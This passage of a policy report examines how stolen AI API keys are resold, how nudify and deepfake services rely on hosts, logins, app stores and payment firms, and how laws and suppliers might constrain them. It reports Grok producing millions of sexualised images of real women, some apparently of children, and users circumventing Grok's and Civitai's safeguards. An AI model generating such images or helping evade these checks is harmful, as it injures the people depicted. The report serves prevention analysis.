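Microsoft considers this reaction evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the group and deterred its members. The members clearly stopped trusting each other, but Microsoft has not published counts of the images they made before and after the seizure. According to the complaint, three of the four named defendants also had tools that worked with other companies' AI services, so they had alternatives to Azure.

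There is also no sign that the defendants have been punished. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, mentions no arrest or judgment against Storm-2139, though it reports arrests in Nigeria linked to the phishing service RaccoonO365 and prison sentences in Egypt for people who ran another phishing service. Although a civil court in Virginia can order a website seized, it has little power over a defendant in Iran.

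### Million-dollar bills and $60 subscriptions

Storm-2139's tools served people who wanted images that Azure prohibited, but other thieves mainly want to use expensive models without paying. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, November 2026) examines break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

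Thieves ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some organisations, and the total at some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thief, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports one case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. These cases are probably worse than typical thefts, since companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss.

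In several incidents, the thief broke into a company's cloud account and switched on the provider's AI models, which the company had never used. Such a company has no reason to set an AI budget or check for AI charges.

Google also found that some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in selling it. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and use them to process subscribers' requests. One mixer charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with a bill of almost $1 million. A reseller that paid for this much usage would need roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover the bill.

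Pooling also protects the seller when a provider revokes a single key. The mixer can send requests through another key, much as the rock-phish gang moved its fake bank sites between hacked computers, and subscribers may not notice the change.

The market also has other sources of supply. Red Sky Alliance describes an operation called Bizarre Bazaar; researchers recorded more than 35,000 attack sessions and found a marketplace selling access to over 30 AI providers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that criminals also exploit free trial credits and resell the access. If keys were better protected, some sellers might open fake trial accounts instead, though identity checks could make that harder.

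### One key used for three weeks

Attackers can do serious harm with a stolen key without running up a huge bill. In September 2026 Anthropic described several groups of hackers who appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The hackers stole one victim's AI keys from its business software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

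During those three weeks, they broke into a French retail chain, looked for weaknesses in an online identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also worked on a website for selling stolen payment-card details. Three weeks was plenty of time, since in another break-in the affiliates went from first access to stealing large amounts of data in only hours.

A few hackers using a model themselves probably send far fewer requests than a mixer with thousands of subscribers, so the stolen key's owner might not notice the extra cost. The account's registered details will also lead an investigator to an innocent company. The provider has a better chance of catching these hackers by examining their requests, because an attack on a retailer is suspicious whoever owns the account.

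### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Spending caps are the most direct protection against large bills. If a thief spends $100,000 a day, a $5,000 cap stops the spending after 72 minutes. Caps would also make stolen keys less useful to mixers. Supplying $1 million of usage from accounts capped at $5,000 would take 200 victims instead of one.

The cap has to cover the customer's whole account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who got around usage limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud. Providers should also require separate approval to raise the cap, or a thief with an administrator's login could remove it. However, a cap can also block legitimate use. A shop that reaches its limit during a sale would lose its customer-service chatbot, so some customers would want a warning first or a higher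 limit.

Short-lived keys limit how long thieves can use a stolen key. If Anthropic's seven-day limit for Defense Access customers had applied to the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole, they would have lost access within a week unless they also stole its replacement. But short-lived keys do less against thieves who control the victim's cloud account, because those thieves can create new keys, as one group in Google's study tried to do.

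Default settings matter because many customers never change them. Microsoft says in its complaint that keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services, even though it advises customers to use its identity system instead for software in regular use. Making the safer identity system the default would protect customers who have not read the advice.

Providers can also search public websites for their customers' keys. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and Sugue reports that some of the thieves in Google's study found working credentials there. Providers have to search quickly, because Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents to look through GitHub for application secrets. At $100,000 a day, each hour's delay costs the victim about $4,200,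 which is a good reason to revoke an exposed key automatically instead of emailing the customer and waiting for a reply. Scanning public code would not find keys stolen from a supplier's private systems, as happened in the ShinyHunters case.

Alerts should work best where the thief's behaviour differs most from the customer's. For example, a sudden 1,000 requests a minute would be easy to detect in the account of a company that has never used AI. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical security incident. A provider could also block heavy use of a newly activated service until an administrator confirms it on a second device. This would delay some honest customers, but usually only once.

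### Who bears the loss

The contract can make the victim responsible. Under the customer agreement Microsoft quotes in its complaint, the customer controls its users' access and is responsible for "any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. A customer might argue that a thief is not one of its users, but it would have to convince the company that runs its cloud services. The provider may choose to cancel the bill, but a victim can't rely on this.

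This gives providers a mixed incentive. Suppose a thief runs up a $100,000 bill and running the models costs the provider $40,000. If the victim pays, the provider makes $60,000 from the theft. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses $40,000. Providers have other reasons to act, including their reputations and the risk of losing customers. Microsoft's staff and lawyers spent months on Storm-2139, whose images embarrassed the company and cost it money. But a provider that expects victims to pay has less reason to build strict caps, which may annoy its best customers.

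Customers have more to lose, but many do not know about the risk until the bill arrives. They may also be unable to prevent the theft, for example when hackers take a key from a supplier.

Card fraud shows how a different liability rule can change behaviour. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Banks and shops bear most of the remaining losses, so they have a reason to pay for systems that detect and block suspicious purchases. AI providers are at least as well placed to detect and block suspicious requests, since they see every request and can refuse further ones.

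The comparison with payment cards has limits. A business has more control over where it keeps its keys than a shopper has over a card number, which every shop needs to see. If providers refunded every theft in full, some customers would be less careful with their keys, and a dishonest one could run a large job and then blame a thief. Cardholders sometimes make false claims too, but a single false claim about AI use could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

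A fairer rule would have customers choose a spending limit and pay for use up to it, while the provider pays for anything above it. A company with a $3,000 monthly limit would then lose at most $3,000 of a $100,000 theft in one month. It would still have a reason to protect its keys, and the provider would have a strong reason to enforce the limit. Customers who never chose a limit could have a low one by default, and accounts that have never used AI models could be blocked from spending on them. American card networks applied similar reasoning in October 2015, when they began making whichever bank or shop had failed to adopt chip technology pay for losses from certain counterfeit cards.

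Such a rule would not help the French retail chain, which lost no money to AI charges. It would also give providers little reason to look for hackers who stay below the limit. To catch them, providers would have to screen even verified customers' accounts for attacks.

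## Nudify services: hosting, sign-in, app stores and payments

Operators of nudify services typically build them on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Most services therefore do not need a stolen key or an account with a leading AI company, and the models' developers cannot switch the models off. But the operators still need a website, customers and a way to collect money, and they often get these through well-known companies.

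Some large companies acted against this abuse in 2025 and 2026. xAI's chatbot Grok appears to have stopped undressing women on request in public replies on X, and by June 2026 obvious searches in Apple's and Google's app stores no longer found nudify apps. Card payments were the best chokepoint against pills advertised through spam, but they now look much weaker as a chokepoint because some sites let customers pay by card and receive the money as cryptocurrency. Nobody has yet measured well whether people make fewer of these images overall.

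### How many people use them

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 181 websites where users could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million.

In 2023 the research firm Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 nudify providers. The institute's later total was two-thirds higher, but this doesn't show that the market grew that much. Graphika's providers averaged about 700,000 visitors each, while the 160 sites for which the institute had traffic data averaged 250,000, so the later total probably includes many smaller sites that the earlier one left out. The institute also counted face-swap sites and general photo editors that lack safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably had harmless purposes. Someone who used three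 sites probably counts as three visitors.

It is even more misleading to compare the institute's traffic figures with those from Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception. Indicator reported that ten leading nudify sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The institute's top ten received 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold so quickly, so the two lists must contain very different sites.

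Indicator's comparison with its own earlier figures, which is a better guide to the trend, shows that visits to the ten sites rose by 4% in six months. Traffic to the main address of one of them, Clothoff, more than doubled, though some of those visitors may have come from its other addresses.

### Who keeps the sites online

In 2025 the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos led the audit of 85 nudify sites, which found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare services and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. The table combines the login figure with the institute's survey of 181 sites and adds a rough judgement of what each supplier could achieve by withdrawing.

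| Supplier | What it provides | Sites using it | Likely effect of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Faster delivery and protection from attacks | 104 of 181 | Some downtime while the site moves |
| Vercel | Website hosting | 28 of 181 | Some downtime while the site moves |
| Namecheap | Domain registration | 65 of 181 | Loss of the address if Namecheap suspends it |
| Google Trust Services | Certificates for secure connections | 58% of 181 | Little, since other free certificates exist |
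| Google Tag Manager | Tools for tracking visitors | 93 of 181 | Little, except to marketing |
| Google sign-in | A login button | 53 of 85 | Extra effort for customers |

These figures overstate how many separate chokepoints there are. Cloudflare automatically obtains Google certificates for many of its customers, so many of the sites with Google certificates probably also use Cloudflare. Cloudflare serves about a fifth of all websites, so nudify operators use it more than website operators in general do, but not because it offers them anything special.

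The Institute for Strategic Dialogue argues that action by a few providers could disrupt a large share of nudify sites. It also warns that the sites' modern software lets them move quickly, so the providers would have to act together and keep acting. Cloudflare, Vercel and Namecheap could easily recognise the abuse, because many of the sites advertise it on their home pages. The institute says there is no suggestion that these companies know how nudify sites use their services.

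Google can intervene unusually easily, because it can see which sites use its login button, and removing the button from a nudify site would harm few innocent people. The site could stay open by asking for an email address and password instead, but a customer who has to create another account for something shameful may give up, much as most of vDOS's PayPal customers did not switch to Bitcoin. Indicator found in late 2025 that six of its ten leading sites still offered Google login, so Google had evidently not removed the button everywhere in response to Lakatos's findings.

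There are also fewer operators than sites. Among 28 busy sites it examined by hand, the institute found at least 12 groups of domains that shared a browser-tab icon, and other groups that shared contact addresses or servers. Some of these links are weak. Ten domains shared an address at Vercel, for example, which serves unrelated customers from the same addresses. Even so, a supplier would do more damage by closing all of an operator's accounts at once than by removing a single site.

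### How the money arrives

Nudify services usually give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. A typical subscription costs $10 to $20 a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and MasterCard on 14. A reference does not prove that the company accepts payments for the site. Some of the references to Square may not mean the payment company, since image generators also use the word for the shape of a picture.

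When the institute followed the payment pages on the 28 busy sites it studied, it found card options that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a Visa checkout, but the intermediary takes the card payment and the site receives cryptocurrency. The card network therefore records a payment to the intermediary, and the site doesn't need its own merchant account.

This removes much of the leverage that banks had in the 2012 card study. Few pill buyers would use an unfamiliar way to pay, but nudify customers can still use a card and may not notice that cryptocurrency is involved.

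Card networks could pressure the intermediaries instead. Lakatos found that some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram to accept cards, either directly or through the company Luxury Fintech. If a few such companies handle most of the money, they may be as good a chokepoint as the three banks that served the spam trade. The institute's survey doesn't show whether they do, because its researchers refused on ethical grounds to pay the operators. Investigators could try cards set to be declined, as brand owners do when they report counterfeit shops. That might identify the intermediary without giving the site any money.

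Even a willing intermediary would have trouble blocking payments by wallet address, because several processors create a new cryptocurrency address for each transaction and a list of known addresses would soon be out of date. The intermediary would instead have to cut off the site as a customer and check that the operator had not applied again under another name.

Some services avoid cards in other ways, such as by accepting Telegram Stars, a currency for purchases inside the messaging app Telegram. Users can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store and spend them on nudify bots, automated accounts that make the images inside Telegram. Apple and Google process the purchase of Stars but do not see what users buy with them. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many of the bots take only Stars or other payments within the app.

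Telegram is the obvious company to act because it can see both the bot and the payment. According to a 2024 Wired investigation that the institute cites, Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists reported them, and new ones quickly replaced them. Some bots tell customers in advance where to find a backup. Freezing a bot's earnings might hurt its operator more than deleting the bot, as it did when PayPal froze booters' balances.

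One site with more than a million monthly visitors pays "dealers" to collect money from its customers. Customers pay a dealer through Venmo, Cash App, Zelle, Revolut or a similar app, and the dealer forwards the money to the site. The operators recruit dealers through a public Google form, offering $1,000 to $5,000 a month. A dealer who keeps 10% would have to handle $10,000 to earn $1,000, or a thousand payments of $10. Payment companies should be able to notice that many strangers are paying one personal account. Closing the account would hurt the dealer more than the site, which could recruit someone else.

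### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was the best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography until it closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently ended its service, and data loss had made it impossible to keep the site running. The notice did not name the provider.

If the notice was accurate, one supplier shut down MrDeepFakes after years of complaints had failed to. The site depended on a large collection of videos and an established community, and it could not buy another collection the way a booter buys another domain. But the only evidence for this explanation is the operators' own statement, and they may have had other reasons to close. About a week earlier, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime.

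The closure of MrDeepFakes would be hard to repeat against a nudify service. Customers supply the photographs and download the results, so a host that deletes the stored images does little harm to the business. Visits to the ten nudify sites that Indicator tracked rose slightly between spring and October 2025, even though MrDeepFakes closed during that time.

### Adverts, search and Meta's lawsuit

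In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Hong Kong company Joy Timeline over adverts for nudify apps sold under the name CrushAI. Meta said Joy Timeline had repeatedly got around Meta's advert checks, and asked a Hong Kong court to stop it from advertising on Meta's services.

The lawsuit may have stopped Joy Timeline, but other advertisers continued. Indicator found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudify tools that had run on Meta's services since 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year. The figures count only the adverts its journalists found, so they do not show whether the total rose or fell after the lawsuit. Meta was better placed than most suppliers to stop these adverts because it could reject them before anyone saw them, but it also earned money from each one it accepted.

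Removing every advert might have less effect than these numbers suggest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb to work out how people reached its ten busiest sites:

| Route to the site | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
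| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Facebook and Instagram together accounted for about 855,000 visits, or 0.5% of the total. YouTube sent 1.8 million visitors and X sent 1.3 million. Adverts probably matter more than their share of visits suggests, because someone who discovers a site through an advert may return by typing its address. Adverts for apps can also send people to an app store, which these figures don't include.

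Search engines sent nudify sites seven times as many visitors as all social media did. Simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to nudify tools on the first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending "the best" tools, including one on a crochet website. Google would therefore have to demote these articles as well as the nudify sites, much as it had to find the hacked pages that promoted fake handbags. Six leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, refused to list nudify apps when the institute asked.

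Demotion would do little to stop customers who already know a site's address, and operators also pay affiliates to find new customers. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million to affiliates, who receive up to 40% of the sales they bring in. If that is true, they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Affiliates can presumably promote a competitor if the site closes, as pharmacy affiliates did.

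### What the app stores removed

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Many people who downloaded them probably wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swap app, so the download count is a poor estimate of abuse.

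Apple and Google deleted most of the apps the group had found. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned nothing in June. Repeating searches that a customer might make gives clearer evidence of a change than counting removed apps.

However, the searches used terms that openly promote undressing. An app with the same ability can be listed as a photo editor or a clothes changer. In July San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). The letters suggest that the stores had not fully solved the problem, even though the obvious searches no longer worked.

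Before approving image-editing apps, Apple and Google could test whether they will undress a picture of an invented person. This would catch nudify apps with innocent names and avoid removing editors that refuse to undress people. An operator could still change how its app behaves after approval, so Apple and Google would have to repeat the test.

App stores have more leverage than web hosts, at least on iPhones, because most people have no convenient alternative. They also have a financial reason to hesitate to ban these apps, since Apple and Google usually take 15 to 30% of in-app sales, or about $18 million to $35 million on $117 million. That is a small amount for either company, and bad publicity may well cost them more. A banned operator can still send customers to a website, but it loses the credibility of being in the store and an easy way to charge them.

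### Seizing deepfake domains

Police have seized the domains of several websites that publish deepfakes. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on CFake, showing 14,000 people. French police also arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of being an administrator of the site.

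In September, Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 more domains, which were used to sell sexual deepfake videos. The videos depicted about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026). The office says it will watch for the same sites under new domains.

Seizing a site's address doesn't necessarily remove its videos, so an operator who is still free can put them on another site. A deepfake site that returns might still lose most of its visitors, as the seized booters did, but neither authority has published traffic figures from after the seizures. The arrest in Nice may have disrupted CFake more than the seizure did if the man was essential to running it.

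The seized sites published or sold finished material, mostly of celebrities. Seizing them does not stop anyone from making new images, and a teenager can use a nudify service to make one of a classmate.

### Grok after the January restrictions

One company controlled both Grok, the AI model that made the images, and X, the social network where people asked for them. At the end of December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs on X and telling Grok to undress the women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

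X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 but left other routes to Grok open. On 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later reported that Grok appeared to have stopped producing such images. Users kept asking for them, with more than 33,000 posts in February and more than 15,000 in March. These counts come from keyword searches, so they will include some harmless requests and miss some requests to undress people.

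Refusing to make the image worked better than trying to deter the user, because asking is easy and people kept doing it after most attempts failed. Requests did fall, but the refusals may not explain all of the decline, since media attention to the scandal also faded. In late March, sexualised images that Grok had made in December were still available on X.

The safeguards may also have worked better in public replies than elsewhere. xAI has sued users it accuses of evading Grok's controls to make sexual images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company says its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections", but Minnesota disagrees and says such products generate a staggering amount of child sexual abuse material.

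Some people whom Grok refused probably went elsewhere. The institute found more than 5,700 links to commercial nudify sites in its sample of posts on X, so an alternative was often one click away. Its traffic figures are averages for the whole winter, so they can't show whether those sites gained visitors after 14 January. Even if everyone Grok refused had gone elsewhere, the change would have spared women from finding the image posted publicly under their own photograph.

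### What the laws require

American and British laws now put duties on several of these companies. The laws differ mainly in whether they target publishing an image or supplying the tool that makes it.

| | Take It Down Act (United States) | Crime and Policing Act, section 99 (Britain) | Minnesota's nudification law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Publishing intimate images without consent | Making or supplying nudify tools | Offering or advertising nudify tools |
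| Maximum penalty for companies | $53,088 per violation of the removal duty | A fine, with up to three years in prison for individuals | $500,000 per access, download or use |
| Status | Removal duty enforced since 19 May 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), America's consumer protection regulator, enforces this duty. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty applies to services that provide a forum for user content. A nudify site that sends an image only to the customer who ordered it may therefore not be covered. The Act helps a victim who finds an image online, but by then other people may have saved it.

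Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further by making it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a nudify tool. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing the tool for nudifying images. A supplier has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This gives makers of general photo editors a reason to add safeguards.

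The British law also affects hosts. A company that stores a nudify tool for a customer does not commit the offence if it was unaware of the tool and removes it promptly after finding out. A detailed complaint could therefore make it risky to keep hosting a site. The rule is less strict for companies that only keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, as Cloudflare does for many sites. They need to act only once they know that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered its removal. That section of the law has no specific provision for payment companies or login buttons.

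British companies can commit the offence even when they act abroad. That could matter for one of the busiest nudify sites, which is registered in England and Belize and has terms governed by Estonian law. Its operators use one company to collect the money and another to provide the service, so prosecutors might have to show what each did. An operator with no connection to Britain would be much harder to prosecute.

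The same Act contains a separate 48-hour removal duty. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that executives could face prison if, without a reasonable excuse, they ignore an order from Ofcom, the communications regulator, to remove an intimate image. Britain's main online safety law does not fully cover app stores, and the institute wants the government to change that.

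### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*, Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright, though Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at its operators. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, the owner of a website, app or program must not let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original image did not. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

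The law exempts software that requires the user's own technical skill, which should protect ordinary editing programs and perhaps some open-weight models that users run themselves. It also does not change Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. This may make the ban on advertising nudify tools hard to enforce against Meta or X when someone else wrote the advert.

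xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law restricts free speech and covers harmless pictures, such as shirtless men and people in swimwear, and that the penalties are excessive. TechSpot reports its example of a company whose users make 100,000 such images and which could owe $50 billion. The law's definition does not exclude images made with the subject's consent, which makes the objection about breadth stronger. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

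Minnesota replies that the images do serious harm. Lawmakers passed the ban by 197 votes to one. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it. He ruled that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law violates the right to free speech.

On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is therefore weak evidence of how the court will eventually rule.

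xAI changed Grok's image tools in Minnesota after the ban took effect, as Ticong reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). xAI is a large American company with assets that a state can pursue, so it took the threat of penalties seriously. An anonymous operator registered in the Seychelles has much less to fear from Minnesota, unless the state can persuade the operator's host or payment company to act.

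## Downloadable models: what model-hosting sites can remove

xAI could change what Grok drew because the model ran on computers that xAI controlled. The open-weight image models behind most nudify sites spread differently. People usually get them from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, a general library of AI models, or Civitai, which specialises in making images.

Both sites offer model files for download and also run models for people who don't want to run them themselves. If a site deletes a file, nobody can download it from that page, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and upload it elsewhere. If the site runs the model itself, it can refuse a request or cut off a user at any time, as an API provider can.

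In May 2025, after losing card payments, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 such models. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The deletions made these models harder to find, but hosts have more lasting control over models they run themselves. Hugging Face has made little use of that control.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Most of these models are LoRAs, add-on files trained on one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card can be enough to make one.

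Researchers collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to the end of 2024 and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Many of the subjects were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

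Uploaders choose their own tags, so this count misses models that nobody labelled. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) instead used Civitai's own marker for models of real people. The marker covered about 15% of 221,304 add-on files, or roughly 33,000, a count similar in scale to the tag-based one. Neither method measures how many abusive images people made, because downloaders run the models on their own computers. The tag "sexy" appeared on only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models, but this may undercount those meant for sexual use, because uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose from Civitai's moderators.

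Hawkins and his co-authors also checked 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand. On Civitai, 18% were designed to imitate real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, so Civitai looked like a chokepoint. The "Celebrity" models also came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975.

Civitai's rules did little to stop users from making sexual images of real people. The site banned such images from its pages but allowed models of real people. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes how users got around the rule by downloading a model of a woman's face and another that produced pornography, then combining the two on their own computers or on rented ones.

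### Losing card payments

According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to satisfy them with narrower restrictions. That spring, it banned some extreme material, stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

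These changes did not satisfy the processor, which stopped serving the site on 22 May, a day earlier than planned, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). The next day, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, telling users it had to do so to keep talking to specialist payment companies that might replace the processor.

Maiberg had been reporting on abuse of Civitai's models since 2023, and the site had kept them online. It removed them within days of losing the ability to take card payments, which is good evidence that payment processors have leverage. But President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act the same week, and Civitai also cited that law and the European Union's AI Act as reasons.

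Removing these models met only part of the payment companies' demands. The January ultimatum covered all sexual content, whether or not it showed a real person, but Civitai kept most of its pornography.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Users began saving Civitai's models as soon as the site mentioned pressure from payment processors. They organised on the chat service Discord and wrote software to copy files to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai removed many models sooner than they expected, so they did not save everything. One member of the project said many thousands could not be recovered.

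In July 2025 Wagner and Cetinic gave a journalist their list of at least 50,000 deleted models. That is more than the earlier counts, but uploads had been running at almost 2,400 a month, and another five months at that rate would have brought the "Celebrity" total to about 46,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the journalist checked the list against the archivists' website and found more than 5,000 of the models, about a tenth of those deleted, on Hugging Face.

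The copies had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. Users had to look up the model's original name on the archivists' website, which linked to the copy. This step probably deterred casual users but would not have hindered anyone already active in these communities.

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. When another news site sent it a list of links a week later, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and invited people to report it. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that most of those uploaders still had accounts, though Hugging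 Face had removed some or all of their files. One user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics.

Hugging Face could have done more with little effort. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash even if it is renamed, so Hugging Face could have checked its files against the researchers' list without opening them. Uploaders could have evaded the check by altering each file slightly, but someone would then have had to update the archive's index. Banning the few people who uploaded most of the copies would also have slowed the project.

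Hugging Face and Civitai could not remove copies hosted elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined about 1,450 models for generating sexual images that users shared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Almost all came through a single public archive. Nearly every model in the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had since disappeared from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded. The archive might be a chokepoint too, but its operators have no reason to cooperate, because it exists to preserve what other sites remove. Some makers also share their models by torrent, which needs no central host.

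The ban may have pushed some of this trade onto 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in posts about tools and models there in July and August 2025, two months after the ban. The delay and the lack of a comparison group make this weak evidence of displacement.

Nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images after the removals. One prolific maker complained on Telegram that they "really affect me", and for a time some people must have had trouble finding the models they wanted. But the maker of a deleted LoRA can replace it in only 15 minutes, using a few photographs.

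Hosts might achieve more by checking models before publishing them. Civitai said it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that were designed to make photorealistic images of minors. They suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. This would work best for models that carry the person's name, because software cannot recognise a model of an unknown private person if the uploader doesn't say who it depicts.

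### Civitai without card payments

Civitai survived, but with far fewer customers. The number of people buying Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency during that time. The booter vDOS lost a similar share of its revenue when PayPal cut it off, although Civitai's figures count buyers rather than revenue.

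In October 2025 Civitai began taking cards again through Stripe, but only on a separate site without sexual content. In April 2026 it moved all mature content to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in *Civitai alternative* that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) lists weekly updates to Civitai until late November 2026, so the business is still active.

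Pressure from payment processors also led Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, to restrict pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. When one host bans models, its users move to another, but processors can put pressure on several hosts at once. Hugging Face, which makes its money in other ways, did not face the same pressure.

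Payment processors may have used up much of their influence over Civitai, because a site that relies on cryptocurrency no longer has a card account they can close. Civitai also said it wanted to build software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no payment company or government could shut it down. If it succeeds, investigators will have many more hosts to deal with.

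### Payment companies and legal pornography

Most sexual images made with AI do not depict a real person, and in many countries adults can legally make them. Critics object that a few payment companies decide whether sites can afford to offer them. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that these companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex workers. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said that Stripe had banned them.

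Payment companies can reply that they must deal with the disputes and bad publicity, and that no company has to serve every legal business. Civitai's case also had victims. Even 404 Media's article says that people used Civitai's models of real people to cause harm, and the site's own rules had not stopped them.

That is a good reason to cut off models of real people, but a poor reason to demand that sites remove all sexual content. A payment processor could instead require proof that anyone depicted had consented, and allow other legal material. A site could then comply and keep its card payments without moving its pornography somewhere the processor has no influence.

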